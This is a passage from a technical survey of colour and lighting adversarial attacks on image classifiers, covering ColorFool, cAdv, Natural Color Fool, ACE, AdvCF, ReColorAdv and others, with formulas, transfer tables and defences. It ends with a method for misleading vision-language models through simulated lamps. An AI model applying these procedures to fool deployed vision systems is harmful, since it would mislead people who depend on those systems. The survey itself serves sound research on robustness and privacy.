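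Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on small CIFAR-10 images. VGG16 correctly labelled 93.6 per cent of the original images but only 5.7 per cent of the recoloured ones. A single random hue shift was enough to fool it on more than 14 per cent of the images. The accuracy of a network adversarially trained against small, norm-bounded noise fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent, so that training gave almost no protection against recolouring. VGG16 kept 69.1 per cent accuracy when its training included randomly recoloured images.

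With only two numbers to adjust, the attacker has little control over which wrong label the model assigns. Targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the targeted attack on ImageNet photographs in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, and it succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time. They also call the recoloured photographs unrealistic, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran had described their own small images as natural-looking.

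### ColorFool: separate rules for skin, sky and walls

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed ColorFool around the observation that a wall or a curtain can plausibly be any colour, while a face cannot. The attack starts with semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to one of 150 categories. It treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive regions and everything else as non-sensitive.

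It then converts the picture to the Lab colour space, which separates lightness from colour and aims to match human perception. L runs from black at 0 to white at 100, a from green at −128 to red at 127, and b from blue at −128 to yellow at 127. ColorFool never touches L. It draws random whole-number shifts for a and b from ranges that depend on the region. In the table, l and u are the lowest and highest values of that channel already present in the region:

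| Region | Shift in a | Shift in b | Colours allowed at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Vegetation | −128 − l to −u | −l to 127 − u | Green to yellow |
| Sky, water | −128 − l to −u | −128 − l to −u | Green to blue |
| Anything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

Suppose a lawn has a values from −40 to −10 and b values from 15 to 50. The permitted shifts are then −88 to 10 for a and −15 to 77 for b. The largest positive shift in a moves the least green pixel to 0, so no part of the lawn turns red. The ColorFool formula applies one pair of shifts to all non-sensitive regions, although the later FilterFool paper describes a separate pair for each region.

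The attacker multiplies every shift by n/N, where n is the number of the current try and N is the maximum. With N = 1,000, a drawn shift of 60 in the a channel becomes 3 on try 50 and 30 on try 500. The attacker then converts the picture back to red, green and blue, rounds the values to whole levels, and queries the classifier, stopping when the label changes. Although the shifts are drawn at random, when Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the attack 500 times on each of 13 photographs, most runs on a given photograph ended in the same wrong label.

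The ranges describe the usual colour of each kind of region, which may be wrong for a particular photograph. An orange sunset with b values from 10 to 60 gets a shift between −138 and −60, so at full strength it must turn blue. Autumn leaves must turn green in the same way. The short list of sensitive regions also leaves out animals and food, so ColorFool may turn a dog purple, and dogs are common in ImageNet. Scaling the shift by n/N makes these colour changes smaller when an early try succeeds.

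### Hiding private scenes

Some of the photographs in the ColorFool tests come from Pixel Privacy, a task from the MediaEval benchmarking initiative. In *Pixel Privacy*, Larson, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked participants to transform photographs shared online so that automatic classifiers could not infer sensitive information from them, while keeping or increasing their visual appeal. The first edition used 60 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and hospitals, from the Places365 scene collection.

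The usual roles are reversed here because the person making the adversarial image is protecting the photograph's owner. In their overview of the next edition of Pixel Privacy, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) therefore call the classifier the "attack model". Participants in that edition had full knowledge of the classifier. In a later edition, according to MediaEval's *Pixel Privacy* page, participants had to make appealing photographs get low scores from programs that rate image quality.

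Recolouring suits attacks that imitate photo filters because people edit the colours of their photographs anyway. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attacks on 50 photographs of each of the 60 kinds of place. ColorFool changed ResNet50's label for 95.9 per cent of them. The same recoloured images changed ResNet18's label in 33.4 per cent of cases and AlexNet's in 49.1 per cent. For the hue-shift attack, the figures were 93.6 per cent for ResNet50, 56.3 per cent for ResNet18 and 71.3 per cent for AlexNet. The filter-based detector that caught 99 per cent of DeepFool images missed about three quarters of the images from each recolouring attack.

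A changed label does not always protect the owner. ResNet50 classified only 55.4 per cent of the original scenes correctly, so the attack may change a wrong label to the right one. The attack also counts as a success if it changes the label from one private kind of place to another.

The ColorFool tests assessed visual appeal with NIMA, a network trained to predict how people would rate a photograph. For images crafted on ResNet50, ColorFool averaged 5.22 on the private scenes, compared with 5.02 for the originals and 4.88 for BIM. But the hue shift also scored higher than the originals, at 5.05, even though it gives skin and skies odd colours, so a high NIMA score is poor evidence of natural colour. On ImageNet, the hue shift scored 4.80, below both the originals at 5.23 and ColorFool at 5.24. The hue shift was also among the attacks that failed the human-rating test by Fazlija and colleagues.

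### Natural colour and transfer

Shamsabadi and colleagues later compared both attacks on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs that they used for BIM and DeepFool. Each row below gives the success rates of one set of images:

| Attack and seen classifier | On ResNet50 | On ResNet18 | On AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift, crafted on ResNet50 | 89.0% | 54.0% | 77.0% |
| Hue shift, crafted on ResNet18 | 42.2% | 93.1% | 75.7% |
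| Hue shift, crafted on AlexNet | 35.9% | 43.1% | 99.4% |
| ColorFool, crafted on ResNet50 | 91.7% | 34.6% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool, crafted on ResNet18 | 22.3% | 93.4% | 54.1% |
| ColorFool, crafted on AlexNet | 11.4% | 14.7% | 99.5% |

When adversarial images are made against ResNet50, the hue-shift attack transfers better than any of the norm-bounded attacks in that comparison. ColorFool transfers better than most of them, but LL-FGSM beats it on ResNet18.

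ColorFool's transfer rate is lower than the hue shift's by about 19 percentage points on ResNet18 and 18 on AlexNet. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the hue shift's large changes across the whole picture, including parts that matter to the classifier. If so, keeping colours natural would directly reduce transfer. One of their own experiments complicates this explanation. It tested ColorFool-r, a version that ignores the special ranges for people, vegetation, sky and water. Its transfer rate from ResNet50 was 36.2 per cent to ResNet18 and 60.8 per cent to AlexNet, less than two points better than the ordinary version, so the special ranges reduce transfer very little.

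The size of the first steps may matter more. The hue shift can turn the colours halfway round the wheel on its first try, so a successful image may lie far beyond the point where the label changes. ColorFool begins with tiny shifts and stops at the first success, so it tends to find a small change that works on one classifier. The hue shift can also alter perceived lightness, which ColorFool does not change. If this explanation is right, an attacker could make ColorFool's images fool other classifiers more often by continuing to strengthen the colour shifts after the first success, though the shifts would become easier to notice.

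AlexNet is the easiest of the three to mislead with images made for another network. It labels 51.7 per cent of the untouched photographs correctly, compared with 65.0 per cent for ResNet18 and 72.6 per cent for ResNet50. An attack counts as successful here when it changes the prediction, so AlexNet's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rates. For example, DeepFool images crafted on ResNet50 hardly ever succeed on AlexNet, although AlexNet gets nearly half the originals wrong.

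A more likely reason is that a weak classifier such as AlexNet often scores its chosen label only slightly above the next one, so a large change can alter the label even if it wasn't fitted to that classifier. By contrast, BIM's small noise, fitted to ResNet50, misleads AlexNet less often than ResNet18, presumably because AlexNet shares fewer of ResNet50's weaknesses. Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report how often a random recolouring, never tried on ResNet50, would change AlexNet's label, so it is unclear how much of the 77.0 per cent is due to transfer and how much to AlexNet's general sensitivity to colour.

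The success rates also give little indication of how badly the classifier errs. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that ResNet50 still labels 16.0 per cent of the ColorFool images correctly, although its prediction stays the same for only 8.3 per cent. The attack therefore turned a wrong label into the right one for at least 7.7 per cent of the photographs. The correct label is among ResNet50's five highest-scoring labels for 87.2 per cent of the ColorFool images, only slightly below the 90.6 per cent for the originals. The hue shift lowers this figure to 76.0 per cent. Of 390 dog photographs, the classifier labelled 319 as another breed after the hue shift and 317 after ColorFool.

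### Recoloured images after defences

The FilterFool comparison applied the same clean-up steps to the colour attacks as to the noise. These are the success rates on ResNet50, the seen classifier:

| Attack | No defence | 7 bits | 3 bits | Median 3×3 | JPEG 100 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 89.0% | 86.6% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 83.1% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 60.7% |

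Both attacks hold up much better than DeepFool, and better than BIM at the stronger settings. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the low spatial frequency of the colour changes.

LL-FGSM, a norm-bounded attack, is again an exception. It had higher success rates than ColorFool at all five of these settings and higher than the hue shift at three of them. Under harsher treatment, the colour attacks succeeded more often than LL-FGSM. At JPEG quality 25, ColorFool succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time and LL-FGSM 57.3 per cent, though the compression itself causes some of the errors at that quality.

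JPEG compression at quality 100 removes very little, yet it undoes a third of ColorFool's successes. Low spatial frequency does not explain this either. Many ColorFool images probably lie just past the decision boundary, as DeepFool's do, because the attacker stops as soon as the label changes. JPEG software also commonly stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which may add to the effect.

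Adversarial training protects less against ColorFool and the hue-shift attack than against noise. Images from both attacks, crafted on an ordinary ResNet50, misled a ResNet50 trained on BIM images more than half the time, far more often than DeepFool or the FGSM variants did. Shamsabadi and colleagues also attacked the defended 110-layer CIFAR-10 network directly. ColorFool's success rate was 99.4 per cent without the defence and 99.9 per cent with it. The hue shift's success rate rose from 86.7 to 96.6 per cent, so training against small noise may have made this network more dependent on colour.

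### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

Bhattad and colleagues used a neural network to choose natural colours. A colourisation network learns from many colour photographs what colours things usually have, then predicts the colours of a black-and-white photograph. The one they used also accepts hints, which are small patches of colour supplied by the user, and a mask that marks where the hints belong. Their attack, cAdv, discards the original colours and uses the network to recolour the image in a way that misleads the classifier.

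They tried two ways of doing this. The first, adjusting the colourisation network's weights, worked easily but produced unrealistic tints, often ones typical of the target label. When the target was "golf cart", a photograph turned green all over, like a golf course. When it was a tench, a fish, a grey road turned blue. The classifier had evidently learned to associate colours with labels.

The second way, which they used for their main results, leaves the network alone and adjusts only its inputs:

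(M*, X*_ab) = argmin J(F(C(X_L, X_ab, M)), t).

Here C is the colourisation network, X_L the lightness of the photograph, X_ab the colour hints and M the mask. F is the classifier and J its loss for the target label t. The attacker backpropagates the gradient of J through both networks, so cAdv needs white-box access to the seen classifier. Because the colourisation network was trained on real photographs, it keeps the colour changes smooth within each object.

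The hints also determine which colours stay the same. For every pixel, the colourisation network outputs a probability for each possible colour. Bhattad and colleagues compute the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is low when one colour has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many colours. A grey road has low entropy and an umbrella has high entropy. They sort the picture's colours into eight clusters and place 50 hints with the original colours in the k clusters with the lowest average entropy. ColorFool uses a fixed list to determine which colours to keep.

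Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on ImageNet photographs from ten very different classes. With k = 4, it made ResNet50 predict the chosen target label 99.8 per cent of the time. Images crafted on ResNet50 transferred to DenseNet121 28.6 per cent of the time and to VGG19 31.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 and 13.0 per cent for BIM.

Varying k, the number of clusters that supply hints, is a better test of how much natural colour weakens an attack than comparing ColorFool with the hue shift, because the rest of the method stays the same. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the attack succeeded on 52.3 per cent of images with hints from one cluster and 38.2 per cent with hints from all eight, though human raters found the eight-cluster images more realistic. BIM's success rate fell to 12.7 per cent after the same compression.

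cAdv images crafted on ResNet50 with k = 4 misled an adversarially trained ResNet152 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for BIM. This result is less impressive given that cAdv misled an ordinary ResNet152 only 14.1 per cent of the time. Most of the attack's failures therefore reflect poor transfer, and adversarial training added little protection.

Bhattad and colleagues suggest one reason why such colours mislead classifiers. In real photographs, a change of colour usually comes with a change of lightness, as at the edge of an object. cAdv keeps the original lightness but adds blobs of new colour, a combination that was probably rare in the classifier's training images. If they are right, the same explanation may apply to ColorFool, which also leaves lightness unchanged.

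### Natural Color Fool: colours borrowed from real photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argue that these attacks transfer poorly because they restrict colour changes too much in order to keep images looking natural. They point out that ColorFool's list of sensitive regions is based on its authors' intuition and that cAdv leaves many colours fixed. Their own attack allows large changes but takes the new colours from real photographs of the same kind of object.

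Natural Color Fool first builds a library from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects. For each of 150 kinds of object, such as cars or mountains, it groups the colour palettes from the photographs into 20 sets and draws one example from each. To attack a picture, the method segments it, draws a library entry for each kind of object in it, and blends the entries in proportion to the area each object covers. The blend is a target distribution H, the proportion of each colour that the new picture should contain.

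The next step moves the picture's colours towards H. In Lab coordinates, each pixel x becomes

x' = T(x − μ_x) + μ_H,

where μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the picture and the target, and T is a 3-by-3 matrix. T has to satisfy TΣ_xTᵀ = Σ_H, where each Σ is a covariance matrix, a table of how widely the three channels vary and how far they vary together. Many matrices meet this condition, and Yuan and colleagues use the solution

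T = Σ_x^(−1/2) (Σ_x^(1/2) Σ_H Σ_x^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_x^(−1/2).

With a single channel, T is the target's standard deviation divided by the picture's. If the picture's b values average 5 with a standard deviation of 10, and the target's average −3 with a standard deviation of 20, then T = 2 and a pixel at 12 moves to 2 × (12 − 5) − 3 = 11.

Segmentation influences the choice of target, but Natural Color Fool then applies the same T to every pixel. A car and a flower that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour. In this respect the method is closer to the hue shift than to ColorFool, although it can vary the colours in many more ways and may also change lightness.

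The attacker draws 50 targets and keeps the one that best misleads a known classifier, measured by the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Gradient steps then adjust the colour transformation T, with each entry allowed to move by at most 0.2. This l_infinity limit applies to T and does not cap the pixel changes. The attacker repeats the procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

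Yuan and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs in the ImageNet format. Their figures count every wrong label, including mistakes on untouched images, so the first row is the baseline. The seen classifier in this table is ResNet18, and ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers:

| Images | ResNet18 (seen) | VGG-19 | ResNet50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
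| Hue shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

Natural Color Fool averaged 54.5 per cent over four seen classifiers and all their unseen targets, compared with 39.5 for the hue shift, 37.6 for cAdv and 27.9 for ColorFool. A separate research group thus confirmed that the hue shift transfers better than ColorFool. On DeiT-S, ColorFool added only 3.4 points to the ordinary error rate.

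The new attack gets most of its strength from the library. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and let the gradient steps adjust the original colours, ResNet50's error rate on images crafted on Inception-v3 fell from 47.6 to 14.2 per cent. Removing the gradient steps and the repeats lowered transfer by an average of 12.5 points.

These rates are high for a colour attack, but they do not show that visible changes transfer better than bounded noise. The norm-bounded attack OPS did much better against a vision transformer, although that test used different photographs and networks.

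With Inception-v3 as the seen classifier, Natural Color Fool caused an average error rate of 48.1 per cent across 11 defences, compared with 38.1 per cent for the hue shift, 34.8 for ColorFool and 27.9 for cAdv. The average on untouched images was about 16 per cent. One defended network, adversarially trained and with layers that remove noise from its internal signals, misclassified 19.8 per cent of the originals and 60.1 per cent of the Natural Color Fool images.

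Two simpler defences, both placed in front of VGG-19, had opposite effects:

| Images, crafted on Inception-v3 | No defence | JPEG | Converted to grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| Hue shift | 45.8% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.1% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

JPEG compression made every attack more successful. Yuan and colleagues explain that compression keeps the false colours but blurs useful details, such as an egret's feathers. It also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs by 6 points, so much of the increase comes from damage that compression does even without an attack.

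Converting an image to greyscale removes the altered colours along with the original ones. With this defence, cAdv raised the error rate by only 1.1 percentage points over untouched images, ColorFool by 4.4 and Natural Color Fool by 11.2. But the conversion also more than doubled the error rate on untouched images for VGG-19, a classifier trained on colour photographs.

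## Colour and lightness curves tuned by gradient

Random recolouring can take hundreds of tries because a failed attempt gives little information about which colours to test next. An attacker with white-box access can instead use the classifier's gradient to improve the colours step by step, as BIM does with noise. The tone curve found in photo editors is a suitable control for this.

### A curve made of straight pieces

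A tone curve is a graph with a pixel's old value on the horizontal axis and its new value on the vertical axis. A straight diagonal leaves the photograph unchanged. Raising the middle of the line brightens it, and an S shape raises contrast by darkening shadows and lightening highlights. Programs such as Photoshop and Lightroom also let the user adjust separate curves for red, green and blue, which tints the picture. Gamma correction is a tone curve set by a single number.

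Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, built an attack (ACE) on a curve of K straight pieces, which they took from earlier work on automatic retouching. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each piece covers 1/K of that range. A weight θ_k sets how far the output rises across piece k, so a value x in that piece becomes

F_θ(x) = θ_1 + … + θ_(k−1) + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θ_k.

The first terms add up the rises of all the pieces below piece k, and the bracket is the fraction of piece k that lies below x. No weight may be negative, so the curve never slopes downwards. The weights add up to 1, which keeps black and white unchanged.

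With K = 4, a pixel at 0.60 lies 0.4 of the way along the third piece, which runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Equal weights of 0.25 leave the pixel unchanged, since 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.60. Weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 move it to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, or from 153 to 158 on the 0–255 scale. These weights give a mild S-shaped curve. Its largest shifts are about 13 levels each, at 0.25, which drops to 0.20, and at 0.75, which rises to 0.80.

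### The loss and the loop

ACE looks for the weights that minimise

f(F_θ(x)) + λ · Σ (θ_i − 1/K)².

The first term is the adversarial one. It comes from a well-known 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner and works directly on logits:

f(x') = max(Z_l − max Z_i, −κ), where the inner maximum runs over all labels i other than l.

Here Z_l is the logit of the original label. If that logit is 5 and the others are 3 and 1, f starts at 2. It reaches 0 where the label changes and can fall further, to −κ, if the attacker wants a clearer error. The second term penalises any curve other than the straight diagonal, on which every weight is 1/K. Without this term (λ = 0), Zhao, Liu and Larson got unrealistic colours.

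In the example with four pieces, each weight is 0.05 from its starting value, so the squares add up to 0.01. At the researchers' chosen setting of λ = 5, the penalty is 0.05. Bending the curve that far is therefore worthwhile if it narrows the logit gap by more than 0.05, so the penalty is only a weak restraint. It also weakens as the number of pieces, K, grows. Dividing the same curve into 64 pieces reduces the sum of squares to a sixteenth. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that more pieces raised the success rate slightly and credited the finer colour adjustment, but some of the gain may come from the weaker penalty.

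The loop runs as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1/K, so that the first image is the original.
2. Apply the curve, run the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.
5. Repeat up to 500 times, stopping early if the loss no longer improves.

In step 3, the gradient passes back through the classifier to the pixels, then to the curve. Increasing θ_i raises every pixel above piece i by the full amount, raises a pixel inside the piece by the fraction of the piece below its value, and does not change darker pixels. For the pixel at 0.60, these rates are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. Each weight's gradient is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its rate.

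A follow-up by the same researchers, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), introduces the Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), which replaces the penalty with fixed limits. Each step moves the weights a set distance α against the gradient g and then clips them:

θ ← clip(θ − α · g/‖g‖_2), with every weight kept between 1/K and ε/K.

The curve formula now divides by the total of the weights, so ε caps how much steeper one piece can be than another. This gives attackers and defenders an exact set of permitted curves, much as an l_p limit does for images, but it does not keep pixel changes small. With ε = 16, the usual setting in the paper, an attacker could give the darkest fifth of the range the maximum weight and everything else the minimum. A pixel at 0.2 would then move to about 3.2/(3.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, a jump of 153 levels. Zhao, Liu and Larson accept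 loose limits because the curve maps equal input values to equal output values however far it bends.

One variant of ACE steers the altered image towards a popular look by adding a term for its squared distance from the same photograph under an Instagram filter. The Nashville and Toaster filters alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1 per cent to 86.2 and 87.8 per cent. Curves tuned towards those two looks lowered it to 8.7 and 8.5 per cent, so nearly all of the effect comes from the tuning. Another variant fits a separate curve to each region and penalises changes to some regions more than others. In the researchers' example, the image looks more realistic when the attack recolours a blanket and leaves the cat mostly unchanged.

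### Sixty-four weights instead of 150,000 pixel values

BIM can move each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image separately. ACE normally has K = 64 weights, or 192 if red, green and blue each get their own curve. (The first paper counts K parameters in total, while the follow-up describes the three channels as independent.)

The formula keeps the changes smooth because it gives pixels with the same value in a channel the same new value, and moves pixels with similar values by similar amounts. An evenly coloured wall therefore stays even. BIM would raise some of the wall's pixels and lower their neighbours, but here the search sums the gradient over pixels for each weight, so these opposing contributions largely cancel. The attacker can only use changes that help when a whole band of brightness moves together.

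ACE still misleads most classifiers. It succeeded on 98.3 per cent of images with ResNet50, 98.5 with VGG19, 98.4 with DenseNet121 and 99.9 with AlexNet. On Inception-v3 it succeeded on 93.2 per cent, compared with 99.1 for BIM with a limit of only 2 levels.

Tuning the weights by gradient matters more than keeping their number small. When Zhao, Liu and Larson drew the weights at random, the attack did worse even with far more tries, and worse still as K grew, because a random draw seldom finds a useful combination of 64 numbers. ColorFool, which also searches at random, fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6 per cent of the same photographs after 1,000 tries, and another 500 tries added less than one percentage point.

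Restricting the attack to colour curves lowers its success rate more against some other models. One of the AdvCF tests targeted NIMA, the photo-rating network, and tried to push 1,000 highly rated photographs below the midpoint of the scale. Iterated noise succeeded every time, even when limited to a single level. Curves guided by the two Instagram looks succeeded on 25.6 and 39.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that NIMA has learned to judge colour in a stable way, so an attack confined to colour has little to exploit. The style guidance also restricted the curves further. Zhao's *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, an entry to MediaEval's 2020 Pixel Privacy task, aimed the colour filter at another image-quality model and reported that the attack was strong but made the photographs less appealing.

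AdvCF also worked against segmentation networks, which are usually scored by how well their predicted regions overlap the true ones. It cut this score to between 28 and 45 per cent of its original value on the seen network, and to between 44 and 77 per cent on unseen networks.

### ReColorAdv: one bounded map for all colours

With a separate tone curve for each colour channel, a pixel's new red value depends only on its old red value, so a scarlet coat and a white wall with the same amount of red get the same change in red. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) removes this restriction. Its attack, ReColorAdv, looks for a single function f that takes a whole colour and returns a nearby one, and applies it to every pixel. Pixels x_1, …, x_n become f(x_1), …, f(x_n), whereas ordinary noise adds a separate change to each, giving x_1 + δ_1, …, x_n + δ_n.

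The attacker defines f on a grid of points in colour space. For a colour between grid points, f is a weighted average of its values at the eight surrounding corners. To keep the result plausible, the attacker limits how far any colour can move along each axis and adds a penalty when neighbouring grid points move in different directions, so if green pixels get lighter, yellow-green ones should too. The attacker then uses gradient steps and clipping to minimise a logit loss like ACE's plus 0.05 times the smoothness penalty.

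The limit in red, green and blue is 0.1 of full scale, or about 25 levels, three times the usual 8. Limiting the function also limits the change to each pixel, so this version of ReColorAdv is norm-bounded and also follows the picture's colours. Laidlaw and Feizi got better-looking results in CIELUV, a colour space that, like Lab, separates lightness from colour. They set the limit there at 0.06 of each axis, which allows a change of 6 units in lightness. By the paper's scaling, it also allows 12 units on each colour axis, although the text gives 3.

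ReColorAdv has many more parameters than ACE. Its CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 in all. Laidlaw and Feizi ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels. Most grid points have no effect on a given image, but many pixels in such a small image have a unique colour, so only the limit on colour change and the smoothness penalty restrict how differently those pixels can change.

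On an undefended ResNet-32, the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv reduced accuracy from 92.2 to 3.0 per cent, and the other version reduced it to 5.9 per cent. Noise within 8/255 reduced it to zero. Converting images to grey did not help. A network trained on grey images fell from 88.3 to 4.1 per cent, so much of the attack must work through lightness. A network trained against noise kept 50.6 per cent accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 30.6 per cent under the noise itself. The hue shift had left a noise-trained network with 8.4 per cent. This suggests that training against noise gives some protection against small colour changes but very little against large ones. Defenders can also train against ReColorAdv directly.

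Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that colour maps and noise together can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, darkening two grey pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.8 by 10 per cent gives 0.45 and 0.72, and noise of 0.03 can then raise the first to 0.48. Noise capped at 0.03 could not produce this result alone, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. Darkening both pixels by the same factor could not either, because the first is now 0.96 of its original value and the second is 0.9.

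### Transfer and clean-up at equal strength

It is unclear from the ACE results whether filter-like changes transfer better, because ACE changed the images much more than BIM did. With images crafted on Inception-v3, ACE misled ResNet50 in 16.4 per cent of cases and AlexNet in 41.1 per cent, compared with 5.0 and 8.2 per cent for BIM. But BIM was limited to changes of 2 levels, and the average l_2 distance from the originals was 13 times as large for ACE. The size of the change also mattered for ReColorAdv. With its limit raised from 16 to 51 levels and larger steps, its transfer rate rose from 4.5 to 15.6 per cent on ResNet50 and from 9.8 to 31.2 per cent on AlexNet.

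The AdvCF paper has a fairer design. Its authors adjusted the strength of each attack until its transfer rates were roughly equal to AdvCF's, and then compared the attacks in other respects. For iterated noise this took a limit of 16 levels. The success rates on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs were:

| Attack, crafted on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (seen) | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
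|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated noise, 16/255 | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| cAdv | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% |

Noise at the level common in transfer studies thus works as well as a tuned curve on three of the four unseen classifiers, even without the techniques that improve its transfer. On the fourth, AlexNet, the colour attacks succeed about twice as often as the noise does. These rates are not comparable with ACE's, because the earlier paper counted only photographs on which the seen and unseen classifiers had originally agreed.

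Curves transferred better between scene classifiers. AdvCF images crafted on a ResNet50 scene classifier misled ResNet18 in 63.6 per cent of cases and DenseNet161 in 51.2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the many features that different kinds of place share, which leave a smaller gap between the classifier's top label and the others.

The next comparison is more informative than the FilterFool tables because the attacks' transfer rates were matched. Zhao, Liu and Larson took the images that misled ResNet50 and counted how many still did so after clean-up. JPEG compression at quality 30, a 3-by-3 median filter, and random resizing and padding each undid the two noise attacks more often than the colour attacks. AdvCF was the most robust overall. Converting the images to grey weakened the colour attacks more than the noise attacks, although ReColorAdv lost the least among the colour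 attacks. At equal transfer rates, filter-like changes therefore withstood ordinary clean-up better in this test, but the test used plain noise rather than the smoothed versions designed to survive filtering.

### Lightness alone

People accept odd lighting more readily than odd colours, because clouds and lamps often change the light in a scene. The Adversarial Lightness Attack (*ALA*; Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore converts the picture to Lab and applies an ACE-style curve only to the lightness channel, which avoids unnatural colours such as purple rivers.

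Their first version kept the rule that the curve must always rise. It succeeded about 10 per cent less often than other white-box attacks of this kind, which they attributed to the rule. With an always-rising curve, whatever was brighter before stays brighter. The final version drops the rule, so this order can reverse. For example, with four pieces and weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25, a lightness of 0.50 becomes 1.00 while 0.75 stays at 0.75, so a mid-grey wall ends up brighter than a pale shirt in front of it. The attacker also starts from random weights instead of the straight diagonal, which makes unfamiliar patterns of light more likely.

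This freedom made the photographs look unnatural, with burnt-out or murky areas, so Huang and colleagues added two constraints. The first keeps the new lightness values between the darkest and lightest values in the original. The second is a term meant to keep weights away from zero, because weights near zero flatten part of the curve and merge different shades into one patch. As printed, however, the formula for this term has the opposite sign and would favour small weights. They tested the attack on ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG19 and MobileNet-v2 with ImageNet photographs, and on scenes from Places365.

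Huang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the tone curve always rise, so its changes are less likely to pass as ordinary photo editing. A curve that falls can reverse light and dark, which photographers rarely do, and when they do, the result looks like a special effect.

### A sequence of retouching steps

*RetouchUAA* (Xie, He and Fang, 2023) imitates the whole process of retouching a photograph, which seldom involves just one curve. The attack first undoes the image's gamma encoding, so that pixel values are proportional to the light in the scene. It then finds the image's five main colours and makes a soft mask for each, giving more weight to pixels whose colour is closer to it. Within each mask, it applies up to 30 operations in sequence, such as changing the hue or white balance.

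Gradients can't directly tune the choice of operation, because options such as "hue" and "white balance" have nothing in between. The attacker instead keeps a table of probabilities for each choice and samples from it with Gumbel-Softmax. This method adds random noise to the log-probabilities and picks the largest, but computes gradients as if the choice were a smooth blend. The attacker can then tune the probabilities and the strength of each operation together, over as many as 1,000 steps.

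Two further terms guide the search. One rewards variety, because the attack otherwise repeats the same few operations. The other comes from a network that estimates how far an image is from professional retouching. Xie and colleagues trained this network on 25,000 expert-retouched photographs that they had degraded with random edits.

RetouchUAA also runs another 30 steps after it first succeeds, to move the image further past the decision boundary, and returns the image that the style network rates closest to professional work. Xie and colleagues report that the extra steps and the variety term notably improve attack strength and resistance to defences. That fits the explanation for ColorFool's fragility, since ColorFool stops as soon as the label changes. Choosing the best-looking image could somewhat reduce the benefit of the extra steps by favouring an image from early in the 30. The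 white-box success rate was close to 100 per cent on Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and MobileNet-v3, for both objects and scenes.

### Lighting and vision-language models

A curve brightens all equally dark pixels, wherever they are. A lamp brightens one part of a room. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, attack vision-language models by adding lamps to the photograph. Each lamp i has a position (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i and a radius r_i, and contributes

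F_i(z) = I_i · exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²))

at the point z. With three lamps, there are only 12 numbers to choose. The sum of the lamps goes to IC-Light, an image generator that redraws the scene under the new light.

Gradients do not pass easily through that generator, so the attacker searches without them. In each of up to 200 rounds, the attacker draws 20 lamp arrangements, scores them on the target model and shifts the next draws towards the best ones. The score includes penalties for looking too different from the original and for placing the lamps too close together.

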